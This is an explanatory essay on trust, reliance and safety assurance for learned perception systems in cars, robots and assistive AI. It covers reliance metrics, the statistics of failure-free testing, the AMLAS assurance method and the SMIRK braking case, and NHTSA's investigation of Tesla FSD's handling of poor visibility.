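# Trust, trustworthiness and reliance in safety-critical robots and assistive AI

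## What trust, trustworthiness and reliance mean for a machine that perceives

Many machines that work around people depend on a learned perception system, which is software that has learned from examples to turn input from a camera or other sensor into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian ahead". Such software helps to drive cars, finds cracks in pipes and bridges, maps damage after disasters, guides robots that feed or lift patients, and describes streets and medicine labels to blind people. It also makes mistakes, and the people who depend on it often cannot notice them. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and regulators all ask when people should depend on it, but they do not all use the same words in the same way.

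Trust is an attitude that a person holds towards something in a situation where they could come to harm. A driver trusts a car's camera software when they expect it to report whatever is in the way. Trustworthiness is a property of the system for a stated task in stated conditions, and it determines whether the system deserves the driver's trust. The same camera may deserve trust under an overcast sky but not in low sun, when glare can wash out part of the image and the software can fail to report a cyclist. Reliance is behaviour, such as looking away from the road and leaving the braking to the system.

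Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can each occur without the others. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later work builds on, describes operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. It also describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. People also commonly rely on things they do not trust. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes who does not trust the ground and tests it before each step, but still puts their weight on it. A blind traveller with one working app and no one to ask may similarly rely on the app without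 trusting it.

Researchers have not always distinguished the terms. *TRUST AND TRUSTWORTHINESS FROM HUMAN-CENTERED PERSPECTIVE IN HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles on trust between people and robots. Ten never define trust, about as many give their own definition, and six use Lee and See's.

### Trust in automation

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Workload and self-confidence also affect the act. A researcher who defined trust as the act itself would therefore attribute the effects of fatigue or a heavy workload to trust.

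A person's trust in a machine can rest on three kinds of information: its performance, its process and its purpose. Performance is what the machine does now and has done in the past, such as how reliably a camera has detected cyclists. Process is how the machine works and whether that method suits the situation. A driver who knows that the system depends on cameras has reason to worry about glare before anything goes wrong. Purpose is why the designers built the machine, and therefore whether they intended it for the present use. A driver might, for instance, be using a motorway system on a city street. Most drivers know a good deal about performance but little about process or purpose, and a thousand uneventful trips are evidence only about similar trips. Trust can also form before a person has seen much of a machine's performance. Lee and See report an experiment in which operators who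 had read a description of an automatic controller's purpose began with high trust in it.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual reliability. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that neither can be inferred from the other, since trust also depends on the person, the context and feeling. Lee and See add two refinements that are important for perception. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability; with poor resolution, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes from moment to moment. A driver whose trust is right on average over a year, but does not change when the sun comes out from behind a cloud, is well calibrated in the loose sense but has low temporal specificity.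 The cyclist needs the driver's trust to follow such changes as they happen.

The standard terms for how people behave when their trust in a machine doesn't match its capability come from a 1997 paper by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley. They define misuse as over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. One such bias is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could help. They trace it most often to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

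A hypothetical case shows how strong that effect can be. Suppose an inspection system flags 99% of cracked welds and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones, and one weld in a thousand is cracked. Among 100,000 welds, the system flags 99 of the 100 cracked ones and 999 of the 99,900 sound ones, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or 9%, point to a crack. An inspector who starts ignoring the alarms will be right about most of them but will eventually pass a cracked weld. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) cites a similar pattern in a study of anaesthesia, where staff took many alarms to be false and ignored them.

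Many philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* surveys accounts on which misplaced trust warrants a feeling of betrayal, which makes sense only towards someone with goodwill or a commitment. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, concludes that people can rely on an AI system but not trust it, because it has no motives and cannot bear blame. Nguyen replies that another form of trust consists in putting a thing's reliability out of mind, as a climber can with a rope. The dispute is partly about what the word means, and engineers can keep using it in Lee and See's sense without settling the matter. But Nguyen's version describes the moment that matters most with a perception system, when the person stops checking it and any error has to be found some other way.

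### Four outcomes

Reliance, unlike trust, leaves a record that an observer can score. The record includes whether the system was right on each occasion and whether the person relied on it.

| | Person relies | Person does not rely |
|---|---|---|
| System right | Correct reliance: the system reports the cyclist and the driver slows | Under-reliance: the system reports the cyclist and the driver dismisses the warning |
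| System wrong | Over-reliance: the system reports a clear road and the driver carries on | Correct rejection: the system reports a clear road, but the driver has seen the cyclist and brakes |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person relies on, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that the person rejects. The lower both rates are, the more appropriate the reliance. The two rates have different denominators, so neither can be calculated from how often the person relies on the machine overall. An error may also be a missing alert, as when the system fails to detect a cyclist and the driver gets no message to doubt.

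*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gives figures for all four cells. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI model. The researchers chose the listings so that the model was right exactly 75% of the time. In the group that saw only the model's overall verdict, 50.8% of decisions followed correct advice, 24.2% rejected correct advice, 14.1% followed wrong advice and 10.9% rejected wrong advice. Wrong advice made up 25% of the trials, so the over-reliance rate was 14.1 out of 25, or about 56%, and the under-reliance rate was 24.2 out of 75, or about 32%.

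Another group also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and the specifications alone, each with a written explanation. Under-reliance fell to about 23%, over-reliance rose to about 64%, and the share of correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Across the experiment's four groups, only the change in responses to correct advice was statistically significant, but there was no sign that the extra information helped anyone spot errors. People agreed with the model more often, and the model was usually right. If they had always agreed with it, 75% of their decisions would have been correct, with an over-reliance rate of 100%. That trade-off might be acceptable for used cars, but where a wrong output can kill someone, a gain in average accuracy does not obviously justify accepting more wrong advice.

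One weakness of the table is that someone who agrees with a machine may already have thought the same thing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a stricter version, which records the person's own decision first and counts only the cases where the machine's advice contradicts it and one of the two is right. Asking for a decision first is now usual in laboratories. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and 20 of them had people decide before they saw the advice. This is harder to do on the road, because a driver who has left the watching to the car has made no first decision to record.

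The outcome table's other weakness is that it grades reliance in hindsight. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes grading reliance by outcome from grading it by strategy. A strategy is appropriate if the person defers to the machine whenever they can expect it to do better than they would. If a system errs once in a thousand cases and a doctor errs ten times, the doctor's strategy of following the system is sound, but the table still classes the one error they follow as over-reliance. Grading by strategy is fairer to the doctor, but a safety investigator needs the outcome table because it counts the errors that got through.

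The table helps explain why high average trust can go with poor reliance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a system that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. Over three yes-or-no decisions, a person who follows the two correct recommendations and overrides the wrong one gets all three right. If they instead follow the wrong recommendation and one correct one, and override the other correct one, they get only one right. Accuracy can therefore range from 33.3% to 100% even though the person follows the system equally often.

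Trust scores also don't show whether people rely on a system at the right times. Suppose a car's system detects cyclists 98% of the time and fails only in low sun, and two drivers both estimate its detection rate correctly. One relies on it in all conditions and so has an under-reliance rate of zero and an over-reliance rate of 100%. The other takes over whenever the sun is low, so the system's errors never affect the driving. A general trust questionnaire would give both drivers the same score, which is why *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, warns that a trust score alone cannot establish good judgement.

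### How a perception system learns

The careful driver in that example knows when the system fails. Even the developers of a learned perception system struggle to know this, because of how they build it.

People first label a large collection of images, marking every pedestrian, car and road sign. The software is usually a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in the pixels of an image and computes a score for each possible label. A training procedure compares the scores with the human labels, computes a penalty (the loss) that grows with the error, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and goes through the collection again and again. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss

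(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

small, where x_i is one of n images, y_i its label, f_θ(x_i) the network's output and L the penalty for the difference. Developers then measure the error rate on labelled images that they held back.

Nobody writes down what a pedestrian is at any point in this procedure. An engineer can specify a brake by its stopping distance from a given speed and test it against that figure. No comparable specification covers all of a child in a carnival costume, a person in a wheelchair and a pair of legs below a van door. Labelled images are used instead of a definition, and the network may pick up any regularity in them that lowers the loss, including unintended ones, such as the zebra crossings where pedestrians tend to appear. Systems that combine images with text can fail in a similar way. Mishra and colleagues cite work on models that hardly use a picture when answering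 questions about it and rely largely on common patterns in language. They note that accuracy on the task does not reveal this.

The measured error rate is an average over images like those in the collection. The collection may contain few or no images of scenes like low sun on a wet road, a lorry lying on its side or a street after an earthquake, and the test result then gives little guidance about them. Errors also cluster because consecutive video frames share conditions such as glare, so a network that is right on 99.9% of frames can still be wrong for several seconds at a time. It will often give a wrong answer a high confidence score, because training rewards it for telling the known labels apart and not for recognising an image that fits none of them. Users cannot rely on their own sense of what is difficult either, because a scene that the software gets wrong may look clear to a person,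 who then has no cue to start paying attention.

### Five questions

How much damage such an error does depends on the setting, and five questions bring out the differences between one setting and another.

1. Who relies on the system? The owner of a car chose it. A patient whom a robot lifts may have had no say.
2. What can that person check? A driver can look up at the road and an engineer can send someone to examine the weld, but a blind person who asks a phone to read a label is usually asking because they cannot look.
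3. How long do they have? It may be a second or two at the wheel, and days or weeks for a crack in a bridge.
4. Who is harmed if the error gets through? The cyclist in the glare never relied on the camera at all.
5. Who must be convinced beforehand that the system is good enough, and with what evidence? It may be a regulator, a hospital or the owner of a pipeline, and what developers of safety-critical systems commonly offer them is an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence behind it that the system has the required property in the place where people will use it.

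## How a learned component is argued to be safe enough

A safety case is an assurance case that has to establish safety. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe its parts. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is an observation, measurement or experiment that supports a claim. The argument is the reasoning that shows how the evidence and smaller claims together establish a larger one, and so on up to a single top claim. The case also has to list its assumptions, because a false assumption can invalidate it even if all the evidence is sound.

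Suppose a car's camera software has to detect people at a pedestrian crossing. The top claim might be that in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, the software reports anyone on the crossing in time for the car to stop, failing at most once in a million approaches. A small case for this claim could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A report at 50 metres leaves room to stop | Braking tests on wet and dry roads | Owners maintain their tyres and brakes |
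| The test images represent the crossings the car will meet | Counts of images by light, weather, clothing and age | The car stays in the region where the images come from |
| The software finds people in images its developers have never seen | Results from a separate test team | The labels on the images are correct |
| It performs as well in the car as on stored images | Track tests with dummies | Every car has the same camera in the same position |

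If the manufacturer mounts the camera 20 centimetres higher on next year's model, every test result remains true, but the last assumption fails and the top claim is no longer supported. The third claim has a different weakness, because supporting "one in a million" requires a large number of tests.

### What failure-free testing can show

Let p be the chance of failure on each trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A clean record excludes a failure rate of p with 95% confidence only if a system that bad would have had at most a 5% chance of producing it:

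(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. The crossing software would need three million approaches without a miss.

Fatal accidents are much rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over 10 per billion miles, or roughly one per 100 million. With p = 1/100,000,000, a developer needs 300 million miles without a fatal accident. At an average of 30 mph, one car would take more than 1,100 years to cover that distance, and 1,000 cars driving day and night would take over a year.

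Even then, the developer has shown only that the system is no worse than human drivers. The test is also hard to pass, because a system exactly as safe as the average driver would have only a 5% chance of completing the distance without a fatal accident. A system ten times safer would have a 74% chance. After a single fatal accident, the required distance rises to about 474 million miles. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the public to demand a system perhaps 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, and proving that a system is 100 times safer would take 30 billion miles.

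The formula is valid only if the outcome of each mile is independent of the others. Perception errors violate this condition because they cluster in circumstances such as glare. The miles must also be a random sample of the driving the system will do, so 300 million miles on dry suburban streets provide little evidence of its safety in snow.

The value of p must also stay fixed, and it applies to only one version of the software. Once a developer retrains the network, the miles already driven count as evidence only to the extent that the developer can separately show that the change did not make the software less safe. A company that updated its software monthly and relied only on testing would need about 14,000 cars driving continuously to requalify each version.

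Aircraft makers face even stricter targets and meet them by combining tests with a close examination of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, with no other information, a system that has run for n hours without failure has only about an even chance of running for another n without one. If engineers have studied the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same record supports a prediction of about 10n more. An operator can then start with a small fleet and use each year without failure to justify a larger one, although the first users bear more risk than later ones. This approach requires engineers to examine the design and conclude that it is sound, which nobody can yet do for a network with millions of learned parameters.

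### Guarding the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore place as little trust as possible in the learned part, an approach they call the dependability perspective. A simpler system, which engineers can understand and verify, monitors the learned one and overrides it when it is about to break a safety rule. For example, if a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can check its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. The safety case then needs to include very little about the software that normally flies the drone.

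Driving is harder to guard. A self-driving car uses a neural network to build a model of its surroundings, then plans what to do. Conventional software can check the plan, because braking distances follow known physics, but it has to check the plan against that model. If the network has missed a pedestrian, the software will approve a plan that would be safe if the pedestrian weren't there.

A guard that avoids this problem needs its own way of detecting the pedestrian, such as a simple radar that triggers emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that collisions ahead are only one of many hazards, citing an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency braking systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A more sensitive guard would catch more hazards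 but would also brake hard for harmless objects such as cardboard boxes.

Their preferred solution is to add layers, as nuclear power stations do. One system runs the plant, another intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a simple, verified shutdown system acts last. In a car, a second learned system with different sensors or training could catch many of the first one's errors, so the crude emergency brake would rarely have to act.

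How much a second learned system helps depends on how often the two fail together. If each misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. But if a tenth of the first system's misses come from scenes where both fail, both miss one in 100,000, a thousand times as many. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove independence, and some scenes are hard for any system. In San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and knocked them beneath a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which dragged them several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such an event.

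Extra sensors can also introduce errors when software combines their results. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian walking with a bicycle. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software kept changing her label between vehicle, bicycle and unidentified object, and never correctly predicted her path. Better methods of combining sensors now exist, but Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody knows how to assure them.

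Designers can sometimes make a guard possible by changing the task, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle its own track. Other perception tasks have no simpler guard. When software grades a building's damage from a drone photograph or describes a street to a blind person, the whole task is to interpret the image. Anything that checked the answer would also have to interpret the scene, so the guard would be a person or another learned system.

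### Assuring the learned part

The alternative is to build a safety case for the network itself. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for this, developed at the University of York. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly filter, rejects objects that do not resemble the training data. If the object passes both checks and a set of simple rules, the car brakes. The team limited the system to clear days on empty rural roads, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

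AMLAS has six stages, each of which produces records and a part of the argument.

1. Scoping. Engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements depend on the network. SMIRK's team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, when the driver can still brake, and braking for no reason, which the driver can do almost nothing about.
2. Safety requirements. Engineers translate those hazards into measurable targets for performance and for robustness, which is the ability to cope with varied inputs. SMIRK had to find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, miss at most 7% within 50 metres, and make at most one false detection per 1,000 images.
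3. Data. The images must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurately labelled. Completeness quickly becomes demanding: Hawkins and colleagues calculate that 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. Developers also set aside verification data that the people training the network never see.
4. Learning. Developers train candidate networks, test them and record why they chose one. The choice involves trade-offs, such as accepting more missed pedestrians in return for fewer false alarms.
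5. Verification. An independent team uses the withheld data to look for conditions in which the network fails. Mathematical proof can help, but Hawkins and colleagues caution that proving a network's answer survives tiny changes to an image's pixels says little about rain.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the network in the full system, test it in realistic scenarios and arrange to monitor the assumptions. A car approved only for daylight might measure the light and hand control back to the driver at dusk. SMIRK braked in all 25 of its main pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away or less.

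Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met its requirements, but their published results show that the misses added by its anomaly filter were mostly of one pedestrian. Without the filter, the system made 330 false detections in about 158,000 verification images within 80 metres, twice the permitted rate. The filter cut these to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, which was still within the limits. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of a road worker, the only man in the verification images. The system missed him in 3.8% of his images, up from 0.1% without the filter, while its miss rate for the one adult woman stayed at about 0.1%. The training images included no road workers, so the filter probably rejected him as unfamiliar. The car did brake for him in all four of the main scenarios in which he appeared, but an assessor who saw only the overall miss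 rate would not have noticed the pattern.

The paper is also inconsistent about repeated misses. Its requirements allow the system to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but its results use a limit of 3%. The system with the filter scored 2.3%, which meets only the looser limit.

The size of the verification set is also misleading. Its 208,884 images show only three human figures, in a simulated landscape with almost no variation. They amount to far fewer than 208,884 independent trials, so applying the 3/p rule to them would not give a valid failure rate for real roads.

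A similar problem arises in moving from single images to the behaviour of a car. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a detector that is right in 80% of images can be made more reliable by taking the majority result from several images in a row. With five independent images, the majority would be right 94% of the time. If glare affects all five equally, the figure stays at 80%.

Other researchers criticise the method's scope. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that its safety requirements are always based on the model's performance and robustness. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) objects that it concentrates on development rather than operation, and that engineers must do most of the work by hand with few tools. The first objection is only partly fair, because the deployment stage does require monitoring, although the guidance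 leaves much of the detail to other documents. The method also takes the vehicle's overall safety requirements as given. Later work has extended the approach. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which covers driving software that links vision, language and action, lists several newer methods, including a variant called AMLAS-r.

The two proposals differ most over how much weight to give a network's test results. Bloomfield and Rushby regard careful training and testing as good practice but not as assurance, because no strong method guarantees that performance on the examples will carry over to similar cases. AMLAS gives engineers a way to present test results and expose the assumptions behind them, but it cannot supply that guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that perception will often need both approaches. SMIRK's anomaly filter already acts as a guard, but it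 is itself a learned network and caused most of the missed pedestrians.

### Properties that are hard to write down

Both approaches need someone to state precisely what the system should do. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and the requirements engineers can test. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) shows that the reasons for this gap vary between settings.

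Driving rules are written for human readers. Under the UK Highway Code, drivers who have overtaken should return to the left promptly without cutting in, which no fixed distance can define. The Code also says drivers should not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a car complies with that second rule depends partly on the other driver, so engineers must make assumptions about that driver's behaviour, and the safety argument weakens when those assumptions are wrong.

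Much medical expertise has never been written down. Developers often define success as agreement with specialists, but a network can agree with them for the wrong reasons. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite systems that detected COVID-19 in X-rays using irrelevant features of the images.

The right behaviour for an assistive robot changes with the person using it. A mobility device for a disabled child must adjust its help as the child's skills develop, so a correct requirement may be wrong a year later. Disaster robots must work with several emergency services and follow social, legal and ethical norms while the situation keeps changing. Drones may meet conditions that their training did not cover and that designers cannot list in advance. Engineers can specify each robot in a swarm, but the behaviour that matters emerges from how the robots interact.

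Even a simple rule can leave out something that people take for granted. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. A tool that designs controllers automatically would report that no such robot is possible, because the rule omits the fact that walls do not move.

Requirements can also conflict. The safest way for a car to cross a crowded market square is to wait until the square is empty, which may take hours. Creeping forward is faster but adds some risk. Abeywickrama and colleagues conclude that "optimal safety does not imply optimal trust", because people also judge a machine by whether it is useful, fair and considerate.

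### From a proof of safety to a user's trust

Salehi Fathabadi argues in *The Trust-Safety Divide* that a mathematical proof of safety will not by itself make people trust a robot. Engineers might prove that a train control system never causes a collision under specified track conditions, yet operators who do not understand its decisions may override it and make the railway less safe. The paper proposes that engineers also prove properties related to trust. An action would count as trustworthy if it were safe in its context, predictable for the task and explainable to the particular user.

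The paper reports no experiment, and its evidence is weak. It cites surveys in which 44% of people were comfortable with businesses using AI and 91% of organisations doubted that they were ready to use it safely. Those figures concern AI in general, so they do not show how people respond to a robot with a safety proof. The paper uses the train operators as an illustration and does not report them as an actual case.

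Trust is an attitude, so a proof that users never see or understand cannot shape it directly. But users can benefit from a proof without understanding it. Airline passengers, for example, rely on regulators and the industry's record rather than reading certification documents. An assurance case can support trust in the same indirect way if a competent, independent body examines it.

A proof can also produce too much trust, because it applies only under stated conditions and a user who hears "proved safe" may not know what they are. SMIRK's safety case does not cover night driving or a person lying in the road, so a driver who expected SMIRK to help in either situation would be over-relying on it. Explanations may not solve this, because in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues they showed no sign of helping people notice the model's errors.

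A direct test would give three groups of train operators the same verified controller. Researchers would tell the first group nothing about the proof, the second only that it exists, and the third the conditions under which it holds. They would then compare over-reliance and under-reliance in runs inside and outside those conditions. If Salehi Fathabadi is right, telling operators only that the proof exists should do little to reduce unnecessary overrides. If knowing the conditions helps, the third group should intervene more often when the proof no longer applies, provided they can tell when that happens.

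## Supervised driving: Tesla's warning that its cameras cannot see

Supervised driving automation puts its users in a similar position to those train operators. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, while a person watches the road, takes over when it fails and stays responsible for the car. SAE International, an engineering body, classes this as level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. From level 3 upwards, the system must drive without help anywhere in its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. Driverless taxis are in this higher range. The best-known supervised system, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is level 2 despite its name.

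A driver can catch an error by seeing the hazard and noticing that the car is not responding, but there is little time to do so. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stopped lorry. If it normally brakes gently, at 3 m/s², it has to start 150 metres away. In an emergency the driver can brake at 7 m/s² and stop in 64 metres, but needs perhaps 1.5 seconds to reach the pedal, during which the car travels another 45 metres. That leaves 41 metres, or about 1.4 seconds, between the point where the car should have started to slow and the last point where the driver can react and still avoid a crash. A driver who always acts sooner is safe, but will often override a system that was about to brake anyway.

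A warning from the car can give the driver more time to respond. To give one, the car must detect that its own sensing has become unreliable, which is called degradation detection. Drivers cannot easily detect this themselves, because glare that blinds a camera may leave their own view of the road clear. After detecting the problem, the system needs a fallback, such as stopping or handing over to the driver.

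### The American investigation

In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) of whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. The opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes. In each, a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

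On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, describes this as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's opening notice (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and lists six more incidents for review. NHTSA now suspects a more specific defect, that FSD's degradation detection fails to recognise when poor visibility has impaired the cameras and fails to warn the driver appropriately.

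In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to NHTSA's notice closing the preliminary evaluation (2026).

Tesla began replacing radar with cameras alone in mid-2021 and introduced the degradation detection system as part of that change. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

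Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. An earlier alert could "affect" a crash without preventing it, and the estimate gives no reason to think the update would have changed the other six.

The nine crashes do not give a crash rate, and there may have been others. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

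### From glare to impact

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) goes into detail about timing. For each condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver, and for each level of severity, Tesla has to state four intervals:

1. from an obscurity first coming into view to the system recognising it;
2. from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage;
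3. from first detection to any alert;
4. from the alert to disengagement.

Tesla must also describe any braking, slowing or steering by the car at or before disengagement. The second and third intervals start at about the same moment, so adding all four would overstate the total.

A made-up example shows why the regulator wants each interval separately. A car is again travelling at 30 m/s. Glare blinds its cameras 240 metres from a stationary vehicle, while the driver is looking at the dashboard screen.

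| Stage | Assumed time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Glare begins, system recognises it | 2 s | 60 m |
| Recognition to alert | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Alert to the driver braking | 2.5 s | 75 m |
| Braking to a stop at 7 m/s² | 4.3 s | 64 m |
| Total | 9.3 s | 214 m |

If recognition takes two seconds, the car stops with 26 metres to spare. If it takes three, the car hits the stationary vehicle at about 28 km/h. At four seconds the impact speed is 79 km/h, and at five the car crashes before the driver touches the brake. The same happens when the driver is alerted only just before impact, as in the crashes NHTSA described.

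The interval between alert and disengagement creates a separate risk. If the system disengages one second after the alert and the driver needs 2.5 seconds to respond, nobody is steering for 1.5 seconds, during which the car could travel up to 45 metres. On a bend, that could be enough to leave the lane.

How the car behaves while it waits for the driver can matter more than the alert. In the case where recognition takes four seconds, suppose the car starts to slow at a gentle 2 m/s² as soon as it recognises the glare. By the time the driver brakes, the car has slowed to 24 m/s, and the impact speed falls from 79 km/h to about 20 km/h. However, a car that slows for every patch of haze will annoy its owner and may surprise the driver behind.

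NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and how far away it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. If fog cut the detection distance to 100 metres, the driver in the example could not stop in time even with an instant alert, because reacting and braking take 139 metres. To be safe, the driver would have to slow down before anything appeared.

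For each crash, Tesla has to report the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. NHTSA counts any crash in reduced visibility if FSD was engaged at any point in the 15 seconds beforehand, so handing control to the driver just before impact does not remove a crash from the count.

### Alerts, thresholds and advertising

The driver also has to notice the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla studied how the changes affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. A driver who is looking out of the side window will not see the message in either colour, but would probably hear a chime. However, people learn to ignore a chime that sounds too often, as Parasuraman and Riley's work on false alarms would predict, and this may be why Tesla removed it.

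Other requests address the same trade-off in the software. NHTSA asks for the confidence value that triggers each alert, and whether the driver can swipe the alert away or turn it off. For two detection components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", Tesla must say how many training and test images show fog, glare or dust, and how often each component produced true and false positives and negatives. It must also list changes made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and any resulting increase in missed detections. These counts would show whether Tesla had accepted more missed warnings in return for a smoother ride.

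In the letter, NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency also quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. For each, Tesla must say whether the statement matches the system's intended and demonstrated capabilities, whether it implies more automation than exists, and whether the company has taken or plans steps to correct it.

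Some of the statements are about visibility. In reply to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", and Tesla's account posted that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. Others are about the driver's attention. When a user asked about texting at the wheel, Musk answered "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver who made espresso with FSD engaged, sat with legs crossed away from the pedals and said a nap seemed possible.

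Most owners will have little experience of FSD in dense fog, so their trust in it there must come from other sources, and Tesla's own statements are an obvious one. The existence of the posts does not prove that any of the nine drivers had read or believed them. NHTSA asks Tesla for better evidence, including any research on what customers understand about FSD's limits in poor visibility, how quickly drivers respond when they need to intervene, and which activities and hand positions Tesla considers acceptable.

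Tesla had to answer fully by 12 August 2026 or risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. In early December the case still appeared to be open, with no public sign of a recall or a decision to close it.

### Tesla's position

Tesla's main answer is that the driver is responsible. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that Tesla says drivers must be attentive and intervene when necessary. Tesla also states in a footnote on its website that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

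This settles who should be watching, but it does not make the warning unnecessary. Tesla built a system to detect camera degradation, which makes sense only if supervising drivers need to be told when the cameras are impaired. Even an attentive driver has to guess whether the software has detected the vehicle ahead, and may have about 1.4 seconds to find out, as in the earlier example.

Musk has long argued that adding radar makes a car less safe, because the software must choose between the sensors when they disagree. The Uber crash in Arizona shows that combining sensors can go badly wrong. But disagreement is also useful information. If radar reports a large object that the cameras do not, one of them is probably impaired. A system with only cameras has to detect an impairment from the images themselves.

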